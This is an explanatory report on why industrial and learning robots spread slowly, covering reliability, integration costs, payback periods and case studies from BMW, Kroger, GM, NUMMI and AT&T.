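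These robots do worse on speed than on success rate. The time limits above are generous, since a person can fold a T-shirt in well under a minute and a cardboard box in less. A warehouse robot from Ultra, running a Physical Intelligence model, packed 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). According to the same report, a laundry robot from Weave Robotics worked on its own 92 per cent of the time at a dry cleaner's. If a remote operator covers the remaining 8 per cent, one person can look after twelve such robots at most. One of these partners writes on Physical Intelligence's website that each new model has improved throughput and reliability and made the work less tiring for its remote operators.

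### What carries over from language models

Some of the progress in language models directly helps robots. A robot built on such a model can act on "pick up the object I would use to eat soup" because the model learned from text and pictures what a spoon is for. *π0.7* also uses an image generator, trained partly on web images, to draw what the scene should look like a few seconds later. With those images, the robot could move food from a microwave to a fridge, although all its recordings showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave.

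Training on text does not teach a robot about forces. Robots are also slower to test than language models, because they work in real time, whereas a developer can run a language model through thousands of questions in minutes. Establishing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At 200 seconds each, these would take one robot seven days of continuous work, and the developer has to repeat them after every change to the model. Using more robots shortens the test but raises the cost.

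Robots also have less room for error than chatbots, because people can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, whereas a robot's mistakes, such as dropping a part, take effect immediately. A robot handling one part a minute at the 96 per cent success rate reached at Mercedes would fail every 25 minutes on average.

Developers can still adapt these models much faster than they could program a conventional robot for irregular work. Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside companies in October, according to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). These companies upload demonstrations, train and test a model, and use its failures to decide what to record next. After four days, the start-up Almond had a robot smoothing the rough edges of spacers for its own robots. Another company uses the models in a driverless wheel loader in Utah. Some users had trouble with network connections,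 because the models run on distant computers. Another firm has since shrunk π0.5 by 60 per cent so that it fits on a small computer inside a robot, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*.

Physical Intelligence itself writes that "real-world robotic applications are not easy" and that warehouse automation alone needs an entire company. In October 2026 it had no revenue and was negotiating to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*. American orders for industrial robots have not surged so far. They totaled 36,766 in 2025, slightly above the ten-year average and well below the 44,196 of 2022, according to the Bloomberg column.

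### Humanoid robots at work

Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, with two arms and usually two legs. Their makers argue that factories and warehouses already suit human bodies, so these robots could take over jobs without any rebuilding of the workplace. The plan depends on the robots learning to control their movements from data, because nobody could program them separately for every job.

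The best documented factory trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had worked ten-hour weekday shifts there over about eleven months. They had run for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for over 30,000 cars, taking the parts from a rack and placing them in a fixture for welding robots. People still did this sort of simple feeding job in Volkswagen's body shop in 2015. The robots loaded about 72 parts an hour, or the three parts for one car every two and a half minutes. Figure then retired them in favour of a newer model. A conventional arm could do this job if a better rack held the parts in fixed positions, so a factory could choose that instead of a humanoid or a person.

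Agility Robotics got a paying customer earlier. Since June 2024 the logistics company GXO has used Agility's robot Digit at a warehouse near Atlanta, where it lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor. By November 2025 Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes, an average of about 280 per working day. A person taking 15 seconds per tote would move that many in 70 minutes. The totes are identical and have handles, so the job requires little dexterity. Agility has since listed its shares on Nasdaq, and AIAIAI.FYI reports an 18-month contract to test Digit in inspections of US Air Force aircraft.

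Tesla has fallen far short of its targets for its Optimus robots. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said in early 2025 that the company planned to build about 10,000 of them that year and expected several thousand to be doing useful work by year's end. In January 2026 he said that Optimus was still in development and was not doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories.

Hyundai, which controls the robot maker Boston Dynamics, has set later dates for the humanoid Atlas. In January 2026 it announced that Atlas would put parts in order for the assembly line at its Georgia plant from 2028 and move on to assembly by 2030. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics has shelved a stock-market listing and that Chinese regulators have slowed a rush of listings by humanoid makers.

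Chinese companies ship the most humanoids. The market researcher Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025, including more than 5,000 by AgiBot, about 4,200 by Unitree and about 1,000 by UBTech. The total is about 2 per cent of the number of industrial robots installed that year, and many of the humanoids went to laboratories, schools and shows. UBTech, which sells to factories, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its current model was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality. The company was aiming for 80 per cent by 2027. Xiaomi's 98 per cent success rate at a nut-fitting station is a better result, but at one car a minute it would still mean more than one failure an hour.

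Legs add a safety problem. An industrial arm can stop when something goes wrong, but a two-legged robot falls over if it loses power. A 70-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up releases about 600 joules as it falls, compared with 8 joules in a four-kilogram arm moving at 2 metres a second. Scientific American reports that Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. A robot that needs that much clearance cannot simply take a worker's place on a crowded line.

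Forecasts for humanoids differ by more than a decade. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, called the remaining work a "few-years-away problem". Musk has forecast similar progress, according to The Robot Report, which also reports that Goldberg disagrees. Huang and Musk both sell products that would become more valuable if their forecasts were right. Brooks, who sells a competing kind of robot, expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Researchers in an October 2026 MIT Technology Review report still named data and reliability as the obstacles to general-purpose humanoids, according to a summary by Newsroom America. Investors have sided with the optimists, valuing the humanoid maker Figure at $39 billion in September 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

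Brooks also predicted that in 15 years successful "humanoids" would have wheels and perhaps more than two arms, and would be called humanoids only out of habit. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that he calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". Part of the market is already moving in the direction he predicted. The delivery-robot company Robot.com sells a wheeled humanoid that packs orders, loads boxes and tidies counters, using a model it is developing with Physical Intelligence. 凤凰网's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026) reports that the company had placed nearly 40 with about a dozen customers by June 2026. One loads food into delivery robots at a golf course in New York State.

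## What an installed system costs and when it pays

The arm is usually a small part of the cost of an installed robot. One robot maker told Sanneman and colleagues that integration costs four to five times as much as the robot. That figure comes from one company, but many other firms in the study also worried more about the cost of integration than about the price of arms.

The table breaks down the cost of a $300,000 cell in line with the ratio. The individual amounts are illustrative and vary widely in practice. For example, a cell that stacks boxes on pallets needs few fixtures, while one that picks loose parts out of a bin needs better cameras.

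| Part of the cell | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arm and controller | $55,000 | 18% |
| Gripper | $15,000 | 5% |
| Fixtures, part feeders and tables | $50,000 | 17% |
| Sensors and cameras | $25,000 | 8% |
| Fences, scanners and safety assessment | $30,000 | 10% |
| Programming | $35,000 | 12% |
| Design, installation, links to other machines, test runs | $90,000 | 30% |

Collaborative robots cost roughly half as much as other robots, but halving the price of the arm would cut the total cost of the cell in the table by only 9 per cent.

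Robot makers mass-produce arms, but an integrator often designs a cell for a single place in one factory. Manufacturers told Sanneman and colleagues about long start-up periods in which they and the integrator adjusted a line until it worked. Some had trouble finding an integrator. One manufacturer did the integration itself, made several mistakes at first, and still thought the knowledge it gained was worth the slow start.

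The companies disagreed about whether software would shorten integration. One expected detailed computer models of its production lines to cut integration from several weeks to a few days. Another had a three-dimensional model of an entire line but found that it did not match the real line closely enough to save time. A third said that the new, easily programmed arms did not speed up integration because they were not robust enough for car production. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of robots run by large trained models, still lists high system cost and a lack of common integration standards as barriers.

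Installation can also interrupt production. According to experts cited by the trade publication Manufacturing Dive, replacing a conveyor system may mean stopping it for several days, which can cost millions.

### Payback on one, two and three shifts

Companies most often told Sanneman and colleagues that they decide whether to automate by comparing costs. The simplest comparison is the payback period:

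payback period = installed cost / (yearly savings − yearly running cost)

Suppose the $300,000 cell takes over a job that costs the employer $50,000 a year on each shift, and that maintenance, power and spare parts cost $15,000 a year. On one shift the cell saves $35,000 a year and pays for itself in 8.6 years. On two shifts it replaces two jobs, saves $85,000 a year and pays for itself in 3.5 years. On three shifts it pays for itself in 2.2 years. The $50,000 includes taxes and benefits, so in the United States it corresponds to a wage of about $35,000.

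| Yearly cost of the job on each shift | One shift | Two shifts | Three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 30 years | 8.6 years | 5.0 years |
| $50,000 | 8.6 years | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |
| $75,000 | 5.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |

The number of shifts matters as much as the wage, because the cell costs the same to install whether it works 2,000 hours a year or 6,000. A car plant that runs around the clock can justify a machine that a workshop with the same wages but fewer shifts cannot. One manufacturer told Sanneman and colleagues that in the car industry an installed robot has to run roughly 24 hours a day, seven days a week, for at least seven years. Running costs rise with use. If each shift added $15,000, payback on three shifts would take 2.9 years instead of 2.2.

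The simple formula leaves out interest. A firm that borrows the $300,000, or could have earned a return on it elsewhere, needs longer to break even, especially if the savings are small.

| Interest rate | One shift | Two shifts | Three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 years | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 5% | 11.5 years | 4.0 years | 2.4 years |
| 10% | 20.4 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |

At 12 per cent interest, the cell never pays for itself on one shift, because the first year's interest is $36,000 and the cell saves only $35,000 a year. On three shifts, the interest rate hardly matters.

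The product must also stay in production long enough. If it will sell for only three more years, the cell saves $405,000 on three shifts, a gain of $105,000 before interest. On two shifts it saves $255,000 and the firm loses $45,000. Moving the arm to another job would cover that loss only if the arm were still worth more than four fifths of its original price. Many firms do not try to reuse robots. One manufacturer told Sanneman and colleagues that it is often cheaper to dispose of all the robots from a discontinued line than to reuse them.

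Besides wage savings, companies mentioned quality, space, strain on workers' bodies and the difficulty of hiring. If the one-shift cell also prevented $20,000 of scrap a year, payback would fall from 8.6 years to 5.5. One manufacturer said that the ability to switch products also has real value, but that nobody agrees on how to measure it. But if failures required a worker to spend a quarter of each shift attending to the cell, payback would take 13 years.

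### Many products in small batches

A plant that makes many products has to pay for tooling for each one and loses time at every changeover. Suppose two plants each buy the $300,000 cell and run it one shift a day. The first makes the same part all year. The second makes 40 parts in six batches each, or 240 batches a year, about one every working day.

Suppose also that each part needs $5,000 of fixtures, gripper fingers and programming, so the second plant's cell costs $500,000. If a changeover takes two hours, the cell is idle for 480 of the year's 2,000 working hours. It replaces a worker for the other 1,520 hours, saving $38,000 in labor at $25 an hour. The technician who does the changeovers costs $19,200 at $40 an hour, and running the cell costs $15,000. The plant's net saving is $3,800 a year, so it would need more than 130 years to recover its money. The worker could have switched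 parts in a few minutes without new tooling.

| Plant | Tooling for each part | Length of changeover | Installed cost | Yearly saving | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part | in the price | none | $300,000 | $35,000 | 8.6 years |
| 40 parts | $5,000 | 2 hours | $500,000 | $3,800 | over 130 years |
| 40 parts | $5,000 | 15 minutes | $500,000 | $31,100 | 16 years |
| 40 parts | $500 | 15 minutes | $320,000 | $31,100 | 10 years |

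Robots that learn a new part from an hour of demonstrations would reduce both costs, so they could help the second plant far more than the first. But even in the last row, the second plant has not quite caught up with the first, and ten years is still too long for most firms.

Large companies make the same calculation. One manufacturer told Sanneman and colleagues that automation made sense only for its high-volume products, and that its batches and production volumes were shrinking. Stefan Nusser of Intrinsic, Google's robotics software company, told Manufacturing Dive that some automated processes take a lot of work to set up but run only briefly.

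### What small manufacturers told MIT

Suzanne Berger, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her doctoral student Anna Waldman-Brown studied how automation was spreading among smaller American manufacturers. Their team visited 34 companies with 500 employees or fewer in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona. According to Cyprus Mail's *The robot apocalypse is hard to find*, the team brought a roboticist because they expected to find robots.

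Only one company, an Ohio firm, had bought robots in large numbers in the previous five years, and its new Japanese owner had paid for them. The other Ohio plants had bought one robot between them. In Massachusetts the team found one company that had bought two, and in Arizona three companies that had each added a handful. Most of the machines the team saw dated from before the 1990s, though many had new computer controls. At one company, managers showed the team a computer where workers could enter their daily output in a spreadsheet instead of a notebook.

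Most of these firms had bought advanced machinery, such as computer-guided cutting machines and inspection systems, but they avoided equipment that could pay off only if one customer kept ordering the same part. Nick Pinkston, who runs a company that makes software for automation engineers, said that small firms think in payback periods of as little as three to six months, depending on the contract. With a six-month payback, a plant saving $85,000 a year could spend at most about $42,000 on a cell, which is less than the price of the arm alone in the $300,000 example.

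The need for skilled staff was another obstacle, and some tasks did not suit robots. Michael Tamasi, who owns the Massachusetts company AccuRounds, had recently bought a robot that works with a computer-controlled cutting machine and hoped to add another to load and unload a second machine. He also looked at a robot for polishing metal parts, but it was slow, it could not handle the parts' complex shape, and a worker would still have had to load it.

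The sample is small and the visits predate the latest learning robots. Companies of this size employ 43 per cent of American manufacturing workers, so their reluctance to buy robots matters for the national figures.

### Which vision tasks are worth automating

Computer vision, which is software that recognises things in images, presents the same problem of spreading a fixed cost, even though it needs no robot arm. It could in principle check parts for defects or ingredients for spoilage. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated which visual tasks American businesses would save money by automating, whereas earlier studies had mostly asked whether a machine could do a task.

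They identified 420 visual tasks in an official American database of occupations and surveyed people familiar with each job about how accurate a system would have to be. They used the answers to calculate the cost of collecting data, training a model, retraining it as conditions change, and running it for five years. They then compared that cost with what firms of different sizes pay people to do the task.

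In one study's example, a bakery employs five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. They spend about 6 per cent of their work checking ingredients, so a camera that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year. The estimated engineering cost of a system was $1,765,000 at the start, plus $242,840 a year for maintenance. At the study's interest rate of 5 per cent, a firm would have to be spending about $630,000 a year on a single visual task before the savings from automating it covered the engineering alone.

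Few firms spend that much on one task. Svanberg and colleagues found that firms would save money by automating tasks that account for 23 per cent of the pay for visual work. They also found that 36 per cent of jobs included at least one task that computer vision might do, but only 8 per cent included one worth automating.

The conclusion holds up well when the assumptions change. Doubling the value of a system's work compared with a person's raised the share from 23 to 30 per cent. Even if the data and computing were free and a small team built the system for $165,000, the share rose only to 49 per cent. Maintenance would still cost $122,840 a year, so a firm would need to be spending about $160,000 a year on the task to break even. Because the work is spread across so many small employers, costs have to fall many times over to make each further portion worth automating.

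The study considered only systems that fully replace a person at a task, which is an important limit. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the first study, also lets firms choose a cheaper, less accurate system and keep people for the rest of the task. Accuracy becomes disproportionately expensive near perfection, so stopping short of full automation was often the cheapest choice. The paper estimates that firms acting alone would save money by automating work that accounts for about 11 per cent of the pay for visual tasks, mostly through partial automation. The two studies calculate the saving differently, so the fall from 23 to 11 per cent does not mean that automation has become less attractive since 2024.

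General models that can interpret images have become a common starting point. Li and colleagues note that some tasks need nothing more, while others still need extra data and training. More tasks should therefore be near the $165,000 case than in 2024. Selling one system to many firms would help even more. In both studies, the share worth automating rises sharply when a provider serves a whole industry or economy. But finding those customers and fitting the system into their work takes time. *The last mile problem in AI*, published by Brookings and written by members of the first team, predicts that automation will come in two phases, a disruptive one for tasks where it already pays and a slower one that depends on lower costs or new ways of selling.

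### Adidas's Speedfactories

Adidas opened two highly automated shoe factories, which it called Speedfactories, in Ansbach, Germany, and near Atlanta. Most sports shoes come from Asia, where workers do much of the cutting, stitching and gluing by hand, and new designs take months to reach European and American shops. Adidas wanted to make shoes near its customers and react faster to fashion.

Adidas planned for each of the two factories to make about 500,000 pairs of shoes a year with about 160 staff. Their combined output of a million pairs would have been about 0.25 per cent of the roughly 400 million that Adidas sold each year.

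The Speedfactories still needed too many people to compete with Asian factories on labour cost. At $50,000 a job, 160 people cost $8 million a year, or $16 a pair at full output, before the cost of any machines. If a pair takes an hour and a half of work in an Asian factory at $3 an hour, the labour costs $4.50. These wages are only illustrative, but the gap is wide enough that the Speedfactories had to make money through higher prices for the newest designs or fewer unsold shoes.

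That would have required the factories to make whatever was selling, and they could not. They made mainly running shoes with knitted uppers. Leather shoes with rubber soles, which Adidas sells in large numbers, need a different way of joining the parts.

In November 2019 Adidas announced that it would end production at both sites by April 2020, after two or three years. It planned to use some of the technology at two Asian suppliers, where it expected to use capacity better and have more freedom in designing products. The methods evidently worked well enough to keep, but they had been in the wrong place for saving labour, and two small factories with a narrow range were a poor way to spread the cost of developing them.

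### Kroger's grocery warehouses

In 2018 the American supermarket chain Kroger agreed with Ocado, a British grocery technology company, to build up to 20 automated warehouses for online orders. There, robots run on top of a grid and fetch containers of groceries stored beneath it. According to RetailWire's *Kroger says it will transform grocery e-commerce*, each warehouse was to handle as much as $700 million of orders a year and serve customers up to 90 miles (145 kilometres) away.

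In November 2025 Kroger decided to close three of the eight automated fulfillment centers it had built. The three, in Wisconsin (opened June 2022), Maryland (June 2023) and Florida (June 2021), were to close the following January, when the newest would have run for about two and a half years, based on opening dates from Supply Chain Dive. Durbin (2025), in *Kroger closing automated fulfillment centers in Wisconsin, two other states*, reported that Kroger expected a $2.6 billion charge. In its annual results, Kroger (2026) put the figure at $2.5 billion, mostly a write-down of buildings and equipment whose cost it no longer expected to recover. Kroger also paid Ocado $350 million in compensation for the closures and for cancelling a planned warehouse in Charlotte, according to Ocado (2025).

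Kroger sold more than $16 billion of goods online in its 2025 financial year, enough in total to fill about 23 warehouses of the planned size. But its customers were spread across the country, and a warehouse can serve only those within driving distance. In Florida, Kroger had no supermarkets of its own to draw customers from.

The fees show how much volume matters. Ocado expected to lose about $50 million in fees in 2026 because of the three closures, or about $17 million per site. If that fee stayed the same whatever the site's volume, it would be 2.4 per cent of sales at $700 million a year and 9.5 per cent at a quarter of that volume. Kroger's adjusted operating profit across the whole company is about 3.3 per cent of sales. The fee does not cover the building, the staff or the vans.

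Kroger also had a cheaper alternative. It can deliver from 97 per cent of its 2,700 stores in under two hours, and it has already paid for their shelves and stock. Durbin reports that Kroger's chairman, Ron Sargent, considered stores the better choice in most places because they are closer to customers. Kroger's review of its online business also led to closer partnerships with delivery companies such as DoorDash, and the company expected the review to improve operating profit by $400 million in 2026.

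The consultant Brittain Ladd says he had warned that warehouses built without enough orders would close between 2026 and 2028, if not sooner. In Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Billion dollar flop* (2025), he blames both companies for the choice of locations. Ladd has reason to repeat a warning that proved right, but Kroger's account supports it. Sargent said that the automated warehouses did better in some densely populated areas with strong demand.

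Ocado's *Half Year Results 2025* (2025) reported that the Detroit site, one of those Kroger kept, was on course to handle 50 per cent more than its original design capacity, which would cut the cost of equipment per order by a third. Ocado's British online supermarket uses the same technology. Ocado's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) reported that the supermarket's sales rose 15 per cent and that it made an adjusted pre-tax profit of £12 million, after a loss of £17 million in the same period a year earlier. These are a supplier's figures about its own product, and the British profit is small, but they suggest that the robots were probably not to blame for the American closures.

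Ocado's newest customer seems to have learned from Kroger. In July 2026, Ocado announced a warehouse for a European retailer that already has enough orders to fill just over half of it when it opens (Ocado, 2026). Kroger has delayed its next Ocado warehouse, in Phoenix, by two years.

### A machine that outlasted its contract

The MIT team visited Gent Machine, a family firm in Cleveland with 55 employees that makes parts for refrigerators, airbags and hydraulic pumps. About eight years before the Cyprus Mail's report, the firm won a contract to supply fasteners for Tesla's battery packs, and Tesla soon became its largest customer.

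Gent twice considered robots to assemble the fasteners and twice decided against them, because Tesla would not promise to keep buying for long enough. The contract lasted about eight years before Tesla took its business elsewhere. Rich Gent, who runs the firm with his brother, said that they would definitely have automated the assembly if they had known it would last that long. A cell with the same costs and savings as the $300,000 one would have paid for itself in less than eight years on two shifts and in slightly more than eight on one.

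For the same contract, the firm had spent $1.6 million on a different machine, a computer-controlled cutter that reduced the time to make a part from 38 seconds to 7. It could therefore make about 510 parts an hour instead of 95. If an hour of machine and operator time costs $60, each part saves about 52 cents, and the machine pays for itself after about 3.1 million parts. Making that many would take about 6,000 hours at full speed, or three years on one shift.

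When Tesla left, Gent found another part to make on the cutting machine. A cutting machine needs only a new program, clamps and cutters to make a different part, whereas an assembly cell built for one fastener might then have been worth little more than its robot arm. The cutting machine was therefore the safer purchase, even though it cost several times as much as a typical robot cell.

### Renting robots by the hour

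Some suppliers install a robot and charge for its use, an arrangement they call robots as a service. The customer pays little or nothing upfront, and the supplier maintains the machine. In early 2022 Polar Manufacturing, a Chicago maker of hinges and brackets, was renting a robot arm from the start-up Formic for the equivalent of about $8 an hour, when the local minimum wage was about $15.

Renting helps a firm that has no cash or does not trust its own judgement of the technology. It does not make the installation cheaper, and the supplier still has to recover the cost. To earn back the $300,000 cell over five years at 10 per cent interest, a supplier would need about $79,000 a year, plus $15,000 to run the cell.

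| Hours the robot works in a year | Rent the supplier needs per hour | Cost of a worker per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one shift) | $47 | $25 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $24 | $25 |
| 6,000 (three shifts) | $16 | $25 |

A small workshop on one shift would still be better off with a person. At $8 an hour, even three shifts bring in $48,000 a year, enough to pay for a cell costing about $125,000 on the same terms. A supplier can charge that little only if it installs nearly identical cells for many customers, can move the equipment when a contract ends, or borrows at lower interest rates. This model suits loading boxes onto pallets, which is much the same task in every plant, but not fitting one customer's fasteners.

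Warehouse mobile robots are the easiest to rent. They need little integration, and the supplier can send extra ones for the weeks before Christmas and use them elsewhere afterwards. In Manufacturing Dive, Nusser called mobile robots less risky than a conveyor because the buyer does not have to rebuild the whole workplace.

Renting also shifts the risk of low volume onto the supplier, which then asks for long contracts or compensation. Kroger paid Ocado recurring fees, much like rent, but had to pay $350 million to leave early. The closures hurt Ocado as well. Quilter's *Ocado results highlight just how challenging a year it has been* (2026) quotes an analyst who said that most of Ocado's businesses depend heavily on customers' contracts and on how fully those customers use their warehouses. Suppliers that understand this will turn down the customers with the shortest and least certain orders,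 such as Gent with its Tesla fasteners.

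## Reorganising a plant around machines

A robot cell that is projected to pay for itself can still lose money if the plant around it stays the same. A worker who fits car doors may also notice scratched panels, straighten a bent bracket, fetch bolts when a box runs out and warn the previous station when its parts arrive crooked. A robot that takes over the fitting does none of this. Somebody has to deliver the bolts in a fixed order, inspect the panels beforehand, hold the supplier to tighter tolerances, repair the robot on the night shift and decide when to stop the line. The plant may need different people for these jobs, and a different floor plan.

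*Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (2026) describes firms' early spending on automation as going to the technology alone, with workers and organisational problems treated as an afterthought. This is a judgement drawn from earlier research rather than a count of projects. Historical cases better show how much the neglected work matters.

### Replacing the telephone operator

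The best-documented case is AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network for about a century. Its operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) chose the company for *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* because the usual explanations for slow adoption do not fit it. AT&T had capital, sophisticated managers and enormous scale, knew the technology well and made its own equipment.

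Part of the early delay was technical. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s brought neither savings nor better service, and the machines did not match operators' speed and accuracy until about 1917. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, managers also preferred operators because they thought operators gave a flexible, intelligent service that no machine could copy, and that dialling pushed work onto the customer.

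The operator's job was also tied to nearly everything else AT&T did. She timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped confused callers. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories and numbers assuming she would be there. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits. Nobody could enter a name on a dial that had only numbers, so engineers printed letters beside the digits. The company also had to replace handsets, rewire exchanges or put up new buildings, teach the public to dial, and persuade regulators to approve new prices.

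Feigenbaum and Gross turn this into a simple model. A firm carries out several activities, and each consists of its own task plus one task that all of them share, such as connecting calls. The cost of an activity is

cost = 1 − ½α × (number of its two tasks done by machine) − β (only if both tasks use the same method)

Here α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the benefit of doing both the same way, whether by hand or by machine. Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. Doing both tasks by hand costs 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. If the firm automates only the shared task, the cost rises to 1 − 0.1 = 0.90, even if the machine is free. If it automates both, the cost falls to 1 − 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.65. A manager who tries one machine in an otherwise unchanged plant can therefore correctly conclude that it loses money, even though a complete conversion would save money. Automating only the shared task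 raises the cost whenever β is more than half of α.

The model shows that the argument is coherent but does not measure β at AT&T. Census data offer some indirect support. After cities of up to 100,000 people switched to dial, the number of operators fell by nearly half, while telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers. The work evidently changed along with the machines, but this does not prove that the need for change caused the delay.

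After 1919, automatic telephone switching spread slowly mainly because many markets were small. A network of 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, while one of 2,000 has about two million. The cost of manual switching rose with the number of connections, so machines saved far more money in large cities. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 per cent of the rest.

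On this reading, cost was the main reason for about 59 of the 89 years between the invention and the last manual exchange. Organisation can explain at most the first thirty, when technical problems also contributed. Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to convert its network and Australia from 1912 to 1991, both under state ownership, so AT&T's status as a regulated private monopoly probably did not cause the delay.

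### What General Motors spent

General Motors (GM) bought the machines before reorganising its plants around them. Roger Smith, who became its chairman in 1981, wanted to catch up with Japanese carmakers by replacing labour with robots.

Estimates of what GM spent on automation range from about $40 billion to $90 billion. Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* gives $40–45 billion. The soundest figures come from GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, who said in 1986 that the company had spent $45 billion on its car business since 1980 and planned to spend another $34.7 billion from 1986 to 1989. He said the planned $34.7 billion would have been enough to buy Toyota and Nissan. Smith's two figures total about $80 billion, so the highest estimates probably cover all of GM's investment in the decade.

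Neither sum measures spending on automation alone, because spending on the car business also includes new models, ordinary tools and buildings. Robots were a small part of it. Tech Monitor put GM's share of the robot market at 40 per cent, and American sales in 1985 at 6,748 robots worth $483 million. On those figures, GM would have bought about $190 million of robots that year. Tuck School of Business reports that GM spent $10 billion on new technology and automation in the same year. Even if integration cost five times as much as the robots, the two together would have cost about $1.2 billion. The claim that GM spent $45 billion on robots is therefore wrong, probably by a factor of ten or more.

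### Hamtramck and Saginaw

GM's showpiece car plant, on the border of Detroit and Hamtramck, opened in 1985 with about 260 robots and 50 driverless vehicles. In May 1986 the Wall Street Journal reported that it was making 30 to 35 cars an hour instead of the planned 60.

A case study on a University of Texas website, based largely on a 1991 magazine article, reports that robots smashed cars, damaged one another, fitted the wrong parts and sprayed paint in the wrong places, and that the driverless vehicles often broke down. Some of the more dramatic incidents may have happened only once or twice, but the accounts agree that the plant ran at about half capacity for a year.

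Several of the faults lay in how the plant worked as a whole. Computers monitored the robots but produced more data than the staff had time to read, so adjustments came too late. Equipment from different makers could not exchange information, and GM's attempt to write a common standard progressed more slowly than planned. When a conventional robot fits the wrong bumper, it is usually following its program correctly, but another system has sent it the wrong car or part.

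The other famous project was in Saginaw, Michigan. According to Armstrong and Shah, in *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*, GM announced a "factory of the future" there in 1982, with 4,000 robots, to cut as much as two years from its five-year production cycle. The number of robots must have been a goal, since the whole United States had only about 7,000 at the end of that year. GM eventually ran a much smaller automated axle plant in Saginaw, which closed in 1992.

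GM's internal reports concluded in 1985 that four years of heavy spending had not narrowed the Japanese cost advantage. In the mid-1980s GM made 11.7 cars per employee, Ford 16.1 and Toyota 57.7. This comparison is unfair to GM, which made more than two thirds of its own parts, while Toyota bought most of its parts from other firms. But a study of productivity over three decades by Marvin Lieberman and Rajeev Dhawan of the University of California, Los Angeles, found that GM's plants fell further behind Toyota's between 1984 and 1991.

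Robert Lutz, who held senior posts at several American carmakers, blamed the companies' cost accounting. Their accounts showed a saving whenever a line worker left, but automated plants needed technicians who cost much more, and the plants had to run at full capacity to recover the investment. GM also broke up two of its largest manufacturing divisions and went through two major strikes in the same years, so nobody can say how much of its decline automation caused.

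### NUMMI

GM's joint venture with Toyota, NUMMI, gave it a useful comparison. In 1982 GM closed a car plant in Fremont, California, that was known for absenteeism and poor quality. The two companies reopened it in 1984 as NUMMI, under Toyota's management. Most of the first workers had worked for GM in the old plant, and the United Auto Workers (UAW) still represented them.

In 1986 John Krafcik, an engineer who had worked at NUMMI before joining a research programme at MIT, compared NUMMI's labour hours with those of one GM and one Toyota plant. He adjusted for differences in the cars and in the tasks each plant did.

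| Plant | Hours of labour per car | Assembly defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| GM, Framingham, Massachusetts | 31 | 135 |
| NUMMI, California | 19 | 45 |
| Toyota, Takaoka, Japan | 16 | 45 |

NUMMI needed about 40 per cent fewer hours than Framingham and had a third as many defects. It had robots, mostly for welding, but its equipment was modest compared with Hamtramck's. The big differences were in workers' responsibilities. Small teams wrote down the steps of their own jobs and improved them, and any worker could pull a cord to call for help and stop the line if a fault remained. At most GM plants, workers passed faults along for someone to repair at the end.

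NUMMI had other advantages over Framingham. It made a single small car that Toyota had designed to be easy to build, its new managers could choose whom to rehire, and Framingham was among GM's weaker plants. The wider MIT survey of about 90 plants is a better guide to the role of machines. Its leaders, James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos, estimated in 1990 that automation explained about a third of the differences in productivity between plants, which leaves most of the gap to be explained by design, organisation and management.

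It also helps to standardise a manual task before automating it, because a team that already fits a part the same way every time knows which tolerances matter and what usually goes wrong, and can tell the engineers who program the robot. At Hamtramck, GM introduced new machines, a new building and new car models together, so defects had many possible causes.

### Flexible machines in America and Japan

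A flexible manufacturing system is a group of computer-controlled machine tools linked by automatic transport so that it can switch quickly from making one metal part to another. In a 1986 Harvard Business Review article, Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School compared 35 such systems in the United States with 60 in Japan. He found that the factories used similar equipment very differently.

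| Average per system | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 7 | 6 |
| Kinds of part made | 10 | 93 |
| Yearly output of each part | 1,727 | 258 |
| New parts introduced per year | 1 | 22 |
| Years to develop the system | 2.5–3 | 1.25–1.75 |
| Hours spent cutting metal per day | 8.3 | 20.2 |

Eighteen of the Japanese systems ran unattended for part of the day, while none of the American ones did. Multiplying the second and third rows gives about 17,300 parts a year for an American system and 24,000 for a Japanese one. American firms had paid for flexible machines and then used them almost like transfer lines, which would have cost less per part.

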